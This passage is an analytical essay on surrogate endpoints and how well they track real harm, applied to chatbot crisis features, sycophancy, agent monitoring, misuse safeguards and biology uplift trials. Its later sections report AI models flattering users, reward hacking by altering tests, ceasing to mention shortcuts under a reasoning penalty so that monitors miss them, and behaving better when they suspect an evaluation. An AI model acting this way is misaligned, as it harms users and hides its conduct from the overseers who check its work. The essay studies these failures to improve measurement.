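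To have 80% power, a trial would need about 200 conversations per arm to detect the improvement in replies, but about 510,000 per arm to detect the fall in harm. The company therefore has a strong reason to measure replies.

Now suppose the new version also annoys some users, and 10% of all users move to another product where their risk is 0.5%. Those 10,000 users suffer 50 harms. The 90,000 who stay suffer 108, made up of 81 after good replies and 27 after bad ones. The total is 158, 18 more than before the change. The intervention increases total harm if more than about 5.3% of users leave. The company would still see better replies and, if it counted harms only among its remaining users, a fall in harms from 140 to 108.

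Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values are associated with less harm, but the treatment still increases harm. Chen, Geng and Jia described it in 2007, and VanderWeele analysed its causes in 2013. In the example, the cause is a direct effect, meaning an effect of the intervention on harm that bypasses the surrogate.

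The paradox can also occur when nobody leaves and the intervention works only through the replies. Suppose one conversation in ten carries 41 times the risk of the others. The risk in ordinary conversations is 0.02% after a good reply and 0.06% after a bad one, compared with 0.82% and 2.46% in dangerous conversations. With 80% good replies in both groups, the averages are still 0.1% and 0.3%, and the company should still expect 140 harms. The new version raises good replies to 92% in ordinary conversations but lowers them to 72% in dangerous ones. Good replies overall rise to 90%, as before, but harms rise to 149. A good reply still cuts the risk by two-thirds in every conversation, but the new version improves replies where the risk was already low and worsens them where a bad reply adds far more risk.

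*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern on subscription streaming services. A change can greatly increase viewing among loyal subscribers and slightly reduce it among those about to cancel, so total viewing rises while retention falls. The paper also gives a simple example of confounding. People with more free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer, so an analyst who ignores free time will overestimate how much extra viewing improves retention. In the crisis example, if the replies themselves account for only a quarter of the gap between 0.1% and 0.3%, turning 10,000 bad replies into good ones prevents 5 harms instead of 20.

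### The surrogate index

Using several surrogates at once can reduce some of these errors. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining them into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs two datasets. The experimental dataset records each person's treatment arm and early outcomes, but the experiment ends before the long-term outcome occurs. The historical dataset records the same early outcomes and the long-term outcome for other people, and it need not record whether any of them received the treatment.

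The analyst starts with the historical data and fits a model that predicts the long-term outcome Y from the early outcomes S and from characteristics X that people had before treatment:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst then calculates it for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages in the two arms. If the experiment assigned people completely at random, the estimated long-term effect is

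E[μ(S, X) | Z = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | Z = 0]

When the model is linear, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's coefficient in the historical data and summing the results. In the crisis example, a good reply is associated with a 0.2 percentage point lower risk of harm, and the new version raises the share of good replies by 10 percentage points. The index therefore predicts a 0.02 percentage point fall in risk, or 20 fewer harms per 100,000 conversations.

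That prediction is badly wrong if 10% of users leave. The company could correct it by adding departure as another surrogate. The index would then assign the 0.5% risk to people who left and predict the true increase of 18. But the historical data would have to include later harms to people who had left, which the company could learn about only from outside records. Athey and colleagues make a similar point with advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, so an index based on clicks alone would wrongly favour clickbait. Adding time spent on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

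The index can also be very precise when it is wrong. With 100,000 conversations per arm and the two risks treated as known, the index based on replies alone would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19.4 to 20.6 harms prevented. A direct count would give an expected increase of 18 harms, plus or minus about 34. The index is more precise because it replaces each rare harm with a small predicted risk, which varies far less from person to person. Its interval does not include uncertainty about whether good replies prevent harm.

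### Three assumptions and a test

The estimate equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same prior characteristics, assignment in the experiment is unrelated to what would happen to them in either arm, which randomisation guarantees. Surrogacy means that Prentice's condition holds for all the early outcomes taken together, among people with the same prior characteristics. Comparability means that people with the same early outcomes and prior characteristics have the same long-term risk in the historical data as in the experiment. The historical data must also include people with the early outcomes that occur in the experiment, because the analyst otherwise has no basis for a prediction.

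Without long-term outcomes from the experiment, analysts can't test surrogacy or comparability. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on a California job-training programme for welfare recipients, because they already had its long-term results. They treated Riverside as the experiment and used 13,725 people from three other locations as the historical data. The Riverside programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The estimated effect was only 1.1 points using an index based on the first quarter of outcomes, but 6.1 points using one based on six quarters. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points.

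The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks for two reasons. First, the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so one-sixth of the outcome was already in the predictors. Second, the data contradicted the assumption that people with the same early outcomes and characteristics would have the same long-term employment in Riverside as in the other locations. The researchers found no significant violation of surrogacy with six quarters of surrogates, but long-term employment still differed between such people by about one percentage point. That difference is too small to spoil the estimate here, but an error of that size would be much larger than any effect on the harms discussed above.

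Athey and colleagues also calculated the range of effects consistent with the data when one of the assumptions is dropped. Without surrogacy, the effect on employment could have been anywhere from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Without comparability, it could have been anywhere from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4. Dropping either assumption leaves even the direction of the effect unknown, so the precise estimate came largely from the assumptions.

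### When the intervention is permanent

Job training ends, while a crisis feature usually stays on. Its permanence strains all three assumptions.

Randomisation prevents confounding only while a control arm exists, so confounding returns once the company gives everyone the feature. Even a proper experiment covers only the people who used the product during the test. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop on long-term effects with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. They warn that short experiments over-represent highly active users and may miss occasional users entirely, and that a permanent change will also reach people who join later.

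Surrogacy fails because the feature keeps affecting users after the surrogates have been measured. Suppose two users, one in each arm, behave identically for the first two weeks. In the third month, only the user in the treatment arm sees a helpline number during a crisis, and their risks differ from then on. The workshop's participants recognised this as a general problem with permanent changes to digital services.

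Athey and colleagues derived the size of the resulting error. In a trial with equal arms and no prior characteristics to adjust for, the index misses the average of

(risk in treatment − risk in control, at the same early outcomes) × 4ρ(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the probability that a person with those early outcomes was in the treatment arm. If the intervention barely changes the early outcomes, ρ is close to one-half and the weight is close to 1. The index then misses almost the whole direct effect. This is a likely situation for safety interventions, since most users never trigger them.

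Comparability fails when the intervention changes how the surrogate relates to the outcome. In historical data, a user who stops mentioning suicide may be recovering, but after a year of crisis messages, a user may stop because they have learned to avoid triggering them. Developers can cause a similar failure by optimising the surrogate. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and on day 60, and then sends notifications every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts engagement on day 60 as it did before.

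### Learning from past experiments

A company with an archive of completed experiments can check a surrogate by selecting those that ran long enough to measure the final outcome and examining whether changes that moved the surrogate also moved the outcome. This is better evidence than a correlation across users, because the experiments assigned the changes at random. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) used 123 past Netflix tests in this way to compare rules for deciding which changes to launch. The tests were chosen to resemble the ones Netflix planned to run, and the results led the company to adopt a new surrogate for engagement.

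Across the archive of experiments, estimated effects on the surrogate and on harm will be correlated even if no intervention has any effect, because both estimates come from the same people. If the treatment arm of one experiment contains more fragile users by chance, it will show both more distressed conversations and more harm. In another experiment, the control arm may contain more of them, and both estimates will shift the other way. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by shuffling the treatment labels at random, which removes any real effect, yet the estimates still appear strongly related.

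Making each experiment larger reduces the problem, but adding more experiments of the same size does not. Bibaut and colleagues instead split the users in each arm into separate groups and estimate the effect on the surrogate from one group and the effect on the final outcome from another. A chance imbalance in one group then no longer affects both estimates.

This correction matters for estimating how strongly the surrogate's effects track the outcome's, but it can make it harder to choose between surrogates. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example with two surrogates, A and B. Across experiments, the covariance between true effects on the surrogate and on the outcome is 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so A is better. Shared sampling error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, giving observed covariances of 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the error removes this bias, but it also shrinks the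 gap from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves the uncertainty about each value almost unchanged. Ranking the two as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments.

Provenzano found this pattern in an archive of 262 experiments with 69 candidate surrogates. In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected method ranked a pair of candidates correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. The uncorrected method did well because surrogates with more shared error also tended to track the outcome better. Bibaut and colleagues' work suggests that this won't always hold, since a treatment can make two outcomes that normally move together diverge.

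An archive of this kind would be even less informative about rare harms. In Provenzano's data, real differences between interventions accounted for only about 10% of the variance in measured effects on the final outcome. If each past experiment had a million users per arm and the harm affected 1 in 100,000, each arm would contain about 10 cases, and chance would typically move the difference between arms by 4 or 5 cases. If the interventions' true effects typically changed the count by one case, real differences would account for only about 5% of the variance.

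### Hidden causes, noisy measures and doubtful surrogates

Several methods from 2026 relax parts of the original framework. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (*Many Hands Make Light Work*, 2026) avoid the surrogacy assumption by using similar past experiments to predict a long-term effect directly from short-term effects. The method allows for interventions that keep acting, provided the past interventions did too. They tested it on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using effects from the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. Companies have few comparable experiments on safety features, and even fewer that measured harm.

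*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden confounding. Hung and Chen assume that researchers can't observe the common cause of the surrogate and the outcome but do have two kinds of indirect measure of it. In job training, the hidden cause might be ability or motivation, and the two measures could be a test score from before the programme and a survey of confidence after it. For the crisis feature, the hidden cause would be the severity of a user's distress, and the measures might be the user's earlier conversations and a later questionnaire.

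The measures must satisfy strict conditions. One is that the questionnaire must not help predict harm once researchers account for severity, early outcomes and prior characteristics. In data from Job Corps, a US training programme, Hung and Chen's estimates were close to the experimental results where the standard index was biased. Their method still assumes that the treatment has no direct effect on the final outcome. Researchers could not detect such an effect in either dataset, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome. For example, if the crisis feature drove users to a riskier product, better measures of distress would not correct the estimate.

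Classifier errors cause a more predictable bias. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, consider an unobserved state, such as a user's distress, that carries the whole effect of the treatment. Researchers see only k noisy measures of it. In the simplest case, with independent errors of equal size, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by

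kσ²/(kσ² + v)

where σ² is the variance of the state and v the variance of each measure's error. If the two variances are equal, one measure recovers half the effect and four recover 80%. Several classifiers trained on the same labels would probably share many of their mistakes, so they would help less.

Sometimes researchers observe the harm for at least some people in the experiment but doubt whether a surrogate is valid. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) give the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that won accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two large trials had conflicting results on patients' symptoms. Their method compares a cautious estimate, which does not assume surrogacy, with several estimates that do, and chooses the one with the smallest estimated error from bias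 and random variation combined. In large samples, the method performs at least about as well as the cautious estimate. For rare harms, however, the cautious estimate may be too noisy to reveal a bad surrogate. With 10,000 at-risk conversations per arm, the company in the earlier example should expect 14 harms in one arm and about 16 in the other, a difference too small to show that the index had the direction of the effect wrong.

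### How surrogates have performed on online platforms

The largest published comparison comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 treatment arms from tests of the company's personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict each arm's average effect on that measure over 63 days. The prediction would have led to the same decision as waiting in about 95% of cases. Using the 14-day prediction would not have led Netflix to launch any arm with a significantly negative effect at 63 days.

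Agreement was easy to achieve because most arms had no significant effect. A rule that declared every change ineffective would have matched about 79% of the two-month results. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it, which makes agreement more likely. The index did less well at finding changes that worked. It identified 65% of the arms with a significant benefit at two months, and 79% of the arms it selected had such a benefit. That may still be good enough for a company choosing among many small improvements. Zhang and colleagues calculated that Netflix could make up for the missed successes by running about 53% more tests, and two-week tests would free up enough capacity to do so.

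The workshop reached broadly similar conclusions. Participants largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, although they often differ in size. It was often hard to find a better surrogate than the short-run version of the outcome itself, and participants preferred simple surrogates that decision-makers could understand. They trusted surrogates learned from experiments more than those learned from historical correlations, and concluded that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment.

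These findings concern engagement and other business outcomes, and Sigerson and colleagues mention chatbots only as a place where a similar problem may exist. A suicide attempt has no early portion to measure, the way two months of viewing includes the first two weeks. Participants warned that the short-run version of an outcome may work poorly when the outcome is an infrequent, one-time event, such as a travel booking.

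Participants considered reversals more common in three areas, including changes to signals of content quality, such as clickbait filters. Some long-run experiments in this area found that usage moved one way at first and the other way later. Clickbait filters resemble safety interventions more closely than most product changes do, because they withhold something that users would otherwise click on. Long experiments are also a selective sample, because teams usually stop a test early when the results look very bad. Companies therefore have less evidence on how surrogates behave when a change does damage.

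Engagement and harm also differ in what can be measured after a user leaves. Netflix can correctly record zero viewing for a subscriber who has left, but a chatbot's logs will show zero harm for a distressed user who has left, even if that person later comes to harm.

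## The surrogate endpoints used for AI systems and how well they track harm

Netflix could check its surrogate index against two months of viewing, but developers of chatbots and agents rarely see the outcome they care about. They judge their safety work by what they can observe, such as whether replies follow a policy, whether users like the replies and whether a model visibly misbehaves. They also measure how hard it is for testers to defeat the safeguards and how much a model helps people in a controlled trial. Treating any of these as a measure of harm requires assumptions about what happens outside the product, and most of those assumptions have little evidence behind them.

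### Compliance with a policy

For the October 2025 changes to ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote guidelines that describe good and bad replies in three kinds of sensitive conversation, and outside clinicians reviewed the guidelines. OpenAI then estimated how many users have such conversations and how often the model's replies fell short.

| Users show signs of | Share of weekly users | Fall in non-compliant replies, real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Compliance in automated tests, before and after |
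|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

None of these figures counts harms. The share of weekly users measures how many people write in a certain way, and most of their distress may have nothing to do with the chatbot. A good crisis feature could even raise that share, if users who felt helped came back the following week. The other columns describe the model's replies. A clinician who rates a reply as undesirable is predicting that it could hurt someone, but nobody in the study followed users to see whether it did.

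The figures are inconsistent even as measures of reply quality. For psychosis and mania, non-compliant replies fell by 89% in the automated tests (from 73% to 8%) but by 65% in real traffic. For emotional attachment, they fell by 94% in the tests and about 80% in real traffic. OpenAI chose test cases likely to provoke bad replies and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The clinicians saw smaller improvements, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two comparisons used an earlier version of GPT-5.

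The real-traffic measure also counts every reply that does "not fully comply", however serious the lapse. Suppose that 1,000 replies do not fully comply, 950 because they omit a helpline number and 50 because they encourage a dangerous plan. An update that fixes only 650 of the omissions would cut non-compliant replies by 65% but leave all 50 replies that encourage a dangerous plan.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If two raters each labeled a random half of replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time, and 74%, the midpoint of the clinicians' range, is about halfway from there to perfect agreement. If they each labeled a random 20% undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% is only about a fifth of the way from there to perfect agreement. When experts disagree about whether a reply is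 safe, they cannot all be predicting harm correctly.

The link from compliance to harm therefore depends on clinical judgement, which is a reasonable basis for writing a policy but a weak one for estimating how many people it protects. None of the evaluations that Varadarajan and colleagues reviewed provides a better basis for that estimate. OpenAI also expects its categories and methods to keep changing, so later figures may not be comparable with these. A fall in non-compliance from one year to the next could come partly from a new definition.

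### User approval

Online companies usually judge a change by whether users respond well to it, and an A/B test can measure that response without confounding. But randomisation only guarantees an unbiased estimate of the effect on the outcome the company chose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a change that users approved of in testing but that made the product worse.

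On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before launch, OpenAI had tested the update with a small number of users, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how they used the product. These results and most of the automated evaluations were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the users' response over the testers' concerns.

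By the Sunday after the rollout, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

People often approve of replies that are good for them, which is the assumption behind using approval ratings. A programmer whose code fails to run, for example, will soon notice and press thumbs-down. The assumption fails when a reply pleases a person but makes their problem worse. Suppose an update raises approval by 2 percentage points among 99% of users and by 10 points among the 1% who are losing touch with reality, because the model now agrees with their beliefs. Average approval rises, and it rises most among the users in most danger. This is one form of the surrogate paradox.

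The A/B test also shared a flaw with the training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Training pushed the model towards replies that earn approval, and the A/B test also measured approval. If users reward flattery, the test cannot detect the sycophancy that training on their ratings produces.

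OpenAI names mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns about the April update, but gives no count of people harmed. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that company leaders began receiving emails in March 2025 from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Those emails came before the update, so they cannot be evidence of its effect. But they suggest that a version that had passed the company's checks, including tests of what users liked, was risky for some users. Researchers need trials that measure wellbeing itself to find out how large the effect on people's lives is.

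### Visible misbehaviour

For agents, the surrogate endpoint is the amount of misbehaviour that a monitor detects. Developers assume that this amount rises and falls with total misbehaviour, including what the monitor misses. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and the monitor, often another AI model, can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. One common target is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might alter the tests that its program is supposed to pass.

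Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a case in which mentions of hacking in a model's written reasoning and signs of hacking in its solutions moved in opposite directions. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had been affecting the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) says this happened by accident. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

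Suppose the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, from 1,000 to 1,260. The number the model mentioned would then have fallen from 888 to about 801, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. A monitor that counted mentioned shortcuts would show a fall of about 10%, and one that counted suspicious words would show a fall of 61%, even though the total number of shortcuts had risen by 26%.

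Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. It is much weaker evidence about what caused the 26% rise, because ordinary training can also teach a model to exploit its grader. The exact numbers come from one small run and its comparison, so they may not carry over to other models, but a safety measure could still remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it. Dragan and Popa's post gives this result as a reason for Google's practice of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

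Visible misbehaviour may also become a worse surrogate for other reasons. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent. Many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If monitors miss more misbehaviour as a result, a company could report a steady fall in incidents while the true number stays the same, as with the classifier whose sensitivity dropped in one arm of a trial.

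### How optimisation weakens a surrogate

In both the sycophantic update and Google's training run, developers used a measure to shape the model, which made the measure less informative about what they wanted to know. Part of this loss happens even when nobody games the measure, as a simple model shows.

Let Q be the true quality of a candidate model and S its score on a test, with

S = Q + E

where E is error that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose that Q and E are independent and normally distributed across candidates with a mean of zero. For a candidate with score s, the expected quality is

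E[Q | S = s] = s × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

where σ_Q² and σ_E² are the variances of quality and error. If the two variances both equal 1, a candidate's expected quality is half its score. A developer who tries two candidates and launches the one with the higher score can expect that score to be about 0.8 and the quality about 0.4. With a hundred candidates, the winner's score rises to about 3.5 and its quality to about 1.8. Selection has improved the model, but the score now overstates the quality by 1.8 instead of 0.4, because the developer has also been selecting for luck.

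Training is a more powerful form of selection than picking among finished models, because it can change how a model achieves a high score. A model that learns to flatter raises its approval rating but gives worse advice, so E rises and Q falls. The equation above then no longer applies, and more optimisation can make the model worse.

Policy compliance can have the same problem. OpenAI uses its guidelines both to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance afterwards, and the group of clinicians it consulted both wrote ideal answers and rated replies. The compliance rate would rise whether the model became more helpful or only learned the wording that graders look for. The improvement may still be real, because the guidelines may well describe helpful behaviour.

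Developers can protect a surrogate by keeping it out of training, as Google tries to do with written reasoning, or by reserving some test conversations that the training team never sees. Neither method protects it completely. A company that launches only the versions that do well on a reserved test is still selecting on that test, though more slowly than training would. After enough rounds, this selection has the effect described in the hundred-candidate example.

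### Models that suspect a test

Relying on scores from pre-release tests also assumes that the model will behave in use as it did in the test. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being evaluated, and AI models increasingly recognise this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

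Let a be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, and let m₁ and m₀ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and does not suspect one. The test measures

a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀

and the rate in use has the same form, with a replaced by the share of real tasks that the model mistakes for tests. Take a to be 96%, and suppose that the model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it is suspicious and in 20% when it is not. The measured rate is about 1.8%. If the model suspects a test in only 5% of its real work, the rate in use is about 19%, more than ten times as high.

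The 96% figure doesn't show that m₁ and m₀ differ, because a model may behave the same way whether or not it is suspicious. Evaluators could look for a gap by examining the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but only 40 of 1,000 runs would qualify. In the example, about eight of those would show misbehaviour, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 35% for the misbehaviour rate. The 40 runs may also be unrepresentative, since the scenarios that look most natural to a model may offer less temptation to misbehave. A better comparison would randomly vary the details that make a scenario look artificial while keeping the rest of it the same.

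Evaluators also have to detect the suspicion, which they mostly do by reading the model's reasoning. A model that stops mentioning its shortcuts under pressure could stop mentioning its suspicions too. Evaluators would then record a lower value of a, and the test would look more realistic than it was.

This violates the surrogate index's comparability assumption, though here the change comes from the model rather than its users.

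### Resistance to misuse

When the risk is deliberate misuse, developers measure how well the safeguards work. Google's report splits this into whether the safeguards cover the right requests and how well they withstand attempts to get around them. Testers may record the share of attempts that succeed, or the time and skill a successful attempt took.

To connect effort with harm, a developer needs to know how persistent attackers are, which testers can't measure. Suppose testers find that a new safeguard raises the time needed to break through a system's defenses from 2 hours to 40. It stops only the attackers who would spend at least 2 hours but give up before 40, and only if they don't then succeed with another product. If nearly all attackers quit within an hour, or if the few who matter would work for months, the safeguard changes almost nothing, even though the effort required has risen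 twentyfold.

The same reasoning applies to success rates. If each attempt works with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but an attacker who tries 1,000 times is back at 63%. If the company also bans the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2%, provided the attacker has only one account. The value of the safeguard therefore depends on how the company enforces its rules, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. These figures also assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because people learn from failed attempts and share methods that work.

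Evidence from people who were not professional attackers suggests that ordinary safeguards in mid-2025 hindered users less than might be expected. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of biology novices, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information with both harmless and harmful uses. This result is self-reported and concerns information that developers may not have meant to block, so it is weak evidence about the most dangerous requests. Anthropic and others have also since deployed much stricter biology classifiers.

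### Human uplift trials

A human uplift trial measures what people can do with an AI system that they could not do without it. Its outcome is closer to harm than the result of a test of the model alone, because it is something a person achieves in the world. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory.

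The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomised 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI arm had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five separate tasks representing the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless materials in place of a dangerous virus. Staff who judged the results did not know which arm a sample came from.

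The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per arm, based on the sample size formula for rare harms, adjusted for these higher rates.

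Partial results looked better for the AI arm. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI arm reached the step. A pooled analysis of the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the low completion rates, estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was larger, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. That last comparison is less trustworthy than it appears, because attendance came after randomisation and the AI may have affected who kept coming.

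Completing intermediate steps is itself a surrogate for finishing the work. Participants who got further might have finished with another month, as Hong and colleagues suggest, or they might have met an obstacle that AI advice did not remove. The trial can't show which is true, and this matters a great deal for judging how dangerous the models were.

Because the classifiers were off, the trial puts an upper limit on what they could have achieved in this setting, since a classifier can't remove more help than the model provides. To measure the classifiers' actual effect, researchers would need a third arm using the same models with the classifiers on, to compare with the arm that had them off. At completion rates near 6%, a comparison of this size would have had little chance of detecting an effect.

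### From computer tasks to the laboratory to the world

The laboratory trial also offers a rough check on a cheaper surrogate, performance on computer-based tasks. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' study, which used many of the same models, novices answered biology questions and did computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The corresponding factor for laboratory tasks was about 1.4, which suggests that gains on a computer greatly overstate gains at the bench. However, the two studies differ in tasks, participants and scoring, and ten of the 57 people in the computer study alternated between the two conditions instead of being randomised. The contrast is therefore a reason for caution about computer-based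 results, but it can't be used to convert them into laboratory results.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that is hard to convey in text. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, points to a different cause. It reports that the models often gave participants wrong advice and that models from 2026 advise more accurately. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result was already out of date when the analysis appeared in November 2026, and a new trial might find a larger effect. But better advice in a transcript is still a surrogate, and the computer study shows how much can go wrong between a correct answer and a finished task.

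There is also a gap between completing laboratory tasks and carrying out an attack. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. The 16 practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues named ten problems with uplift trials, and several concern this gap. Researchers have to restrict participants to a few routes to a goal, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. They cannot recruit real attackers, and the students or professionals who stand in for them have different motives. Decision-makers often want to know what people will be able to do in a few years, when they are better at using AI, but a trial measures what its participants can do now.

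Participants also vary widely in how well they use AI, and they know which arm they are in, so part of any effect may come from what they expect AI to do for them. A realistic control group is becoming harder to define now that search engines and office software contain AI. Developers or governments may also keep details secret, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether participants had an hour or a week. These problems, along with the leaky control groups and changing models mentioned earlier, make trials hard to compare over time. Rerunning a trial on a new model also means recruiting a new group of people.

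The laboratory trial handled some of these problems well. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in AI use before randomisation and supplied laptops that blocked AI tools in the control arm, where only 4 of the 76 participants admitted to using AI for help. The researchers could do little about the pace of AI development. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, one of them counts four new frontier models launched during the trial. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. The trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark, and the researcher considers skilled staff scarcer than money.

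The post therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies apply to every model in between. This would be like validating a surrogate against past experiments. The approach works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it does not suit models whose weights anyone can download. It would also take many trials to learn how closely the quick tests track uplift, and none of those trials would measure harm.

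### The case for using surrogates anyway

A trial that counted suicide attempts would need to record about 635 to show that an intervention prevents a fifth of them. No developer should wait for that many attempts before withdrawing a model that visibly encourages them. Within two days of completing the April 2025 rollout, OpenAI had enough evidence from user feedback and internal signals to act, but counts of injuries or deaths could not have settled the matter by then.

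Speed matters most for decisions to stop, which require weaker evidence that a surrogate tracks harm than claims of success do. A company can hold back a model that urges users to act on delusions if it reasonably believes such replies are dangerous, but it has to show that better replies lead to fewer suicide attempts before claiming that a new crisis feature prevents them. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good.

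Surrogates can sometimes support the opposite decision too. While models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could cite the scores as evidence that the models added little risk. This was a fair inference as long as the testers had drawn out the models' full ability, because a model can't pass on information it doesn't have. Once models overtook the experts, the same benchmarks could no longer rule out danger, and the laboratory trial showed that a high score doesn't establish danger either. Because safeguards take months to build, the METR post recommends having them ready before a trial finds that they are needed. The drawback is that early versions will refuse more legitimate scientific questions.

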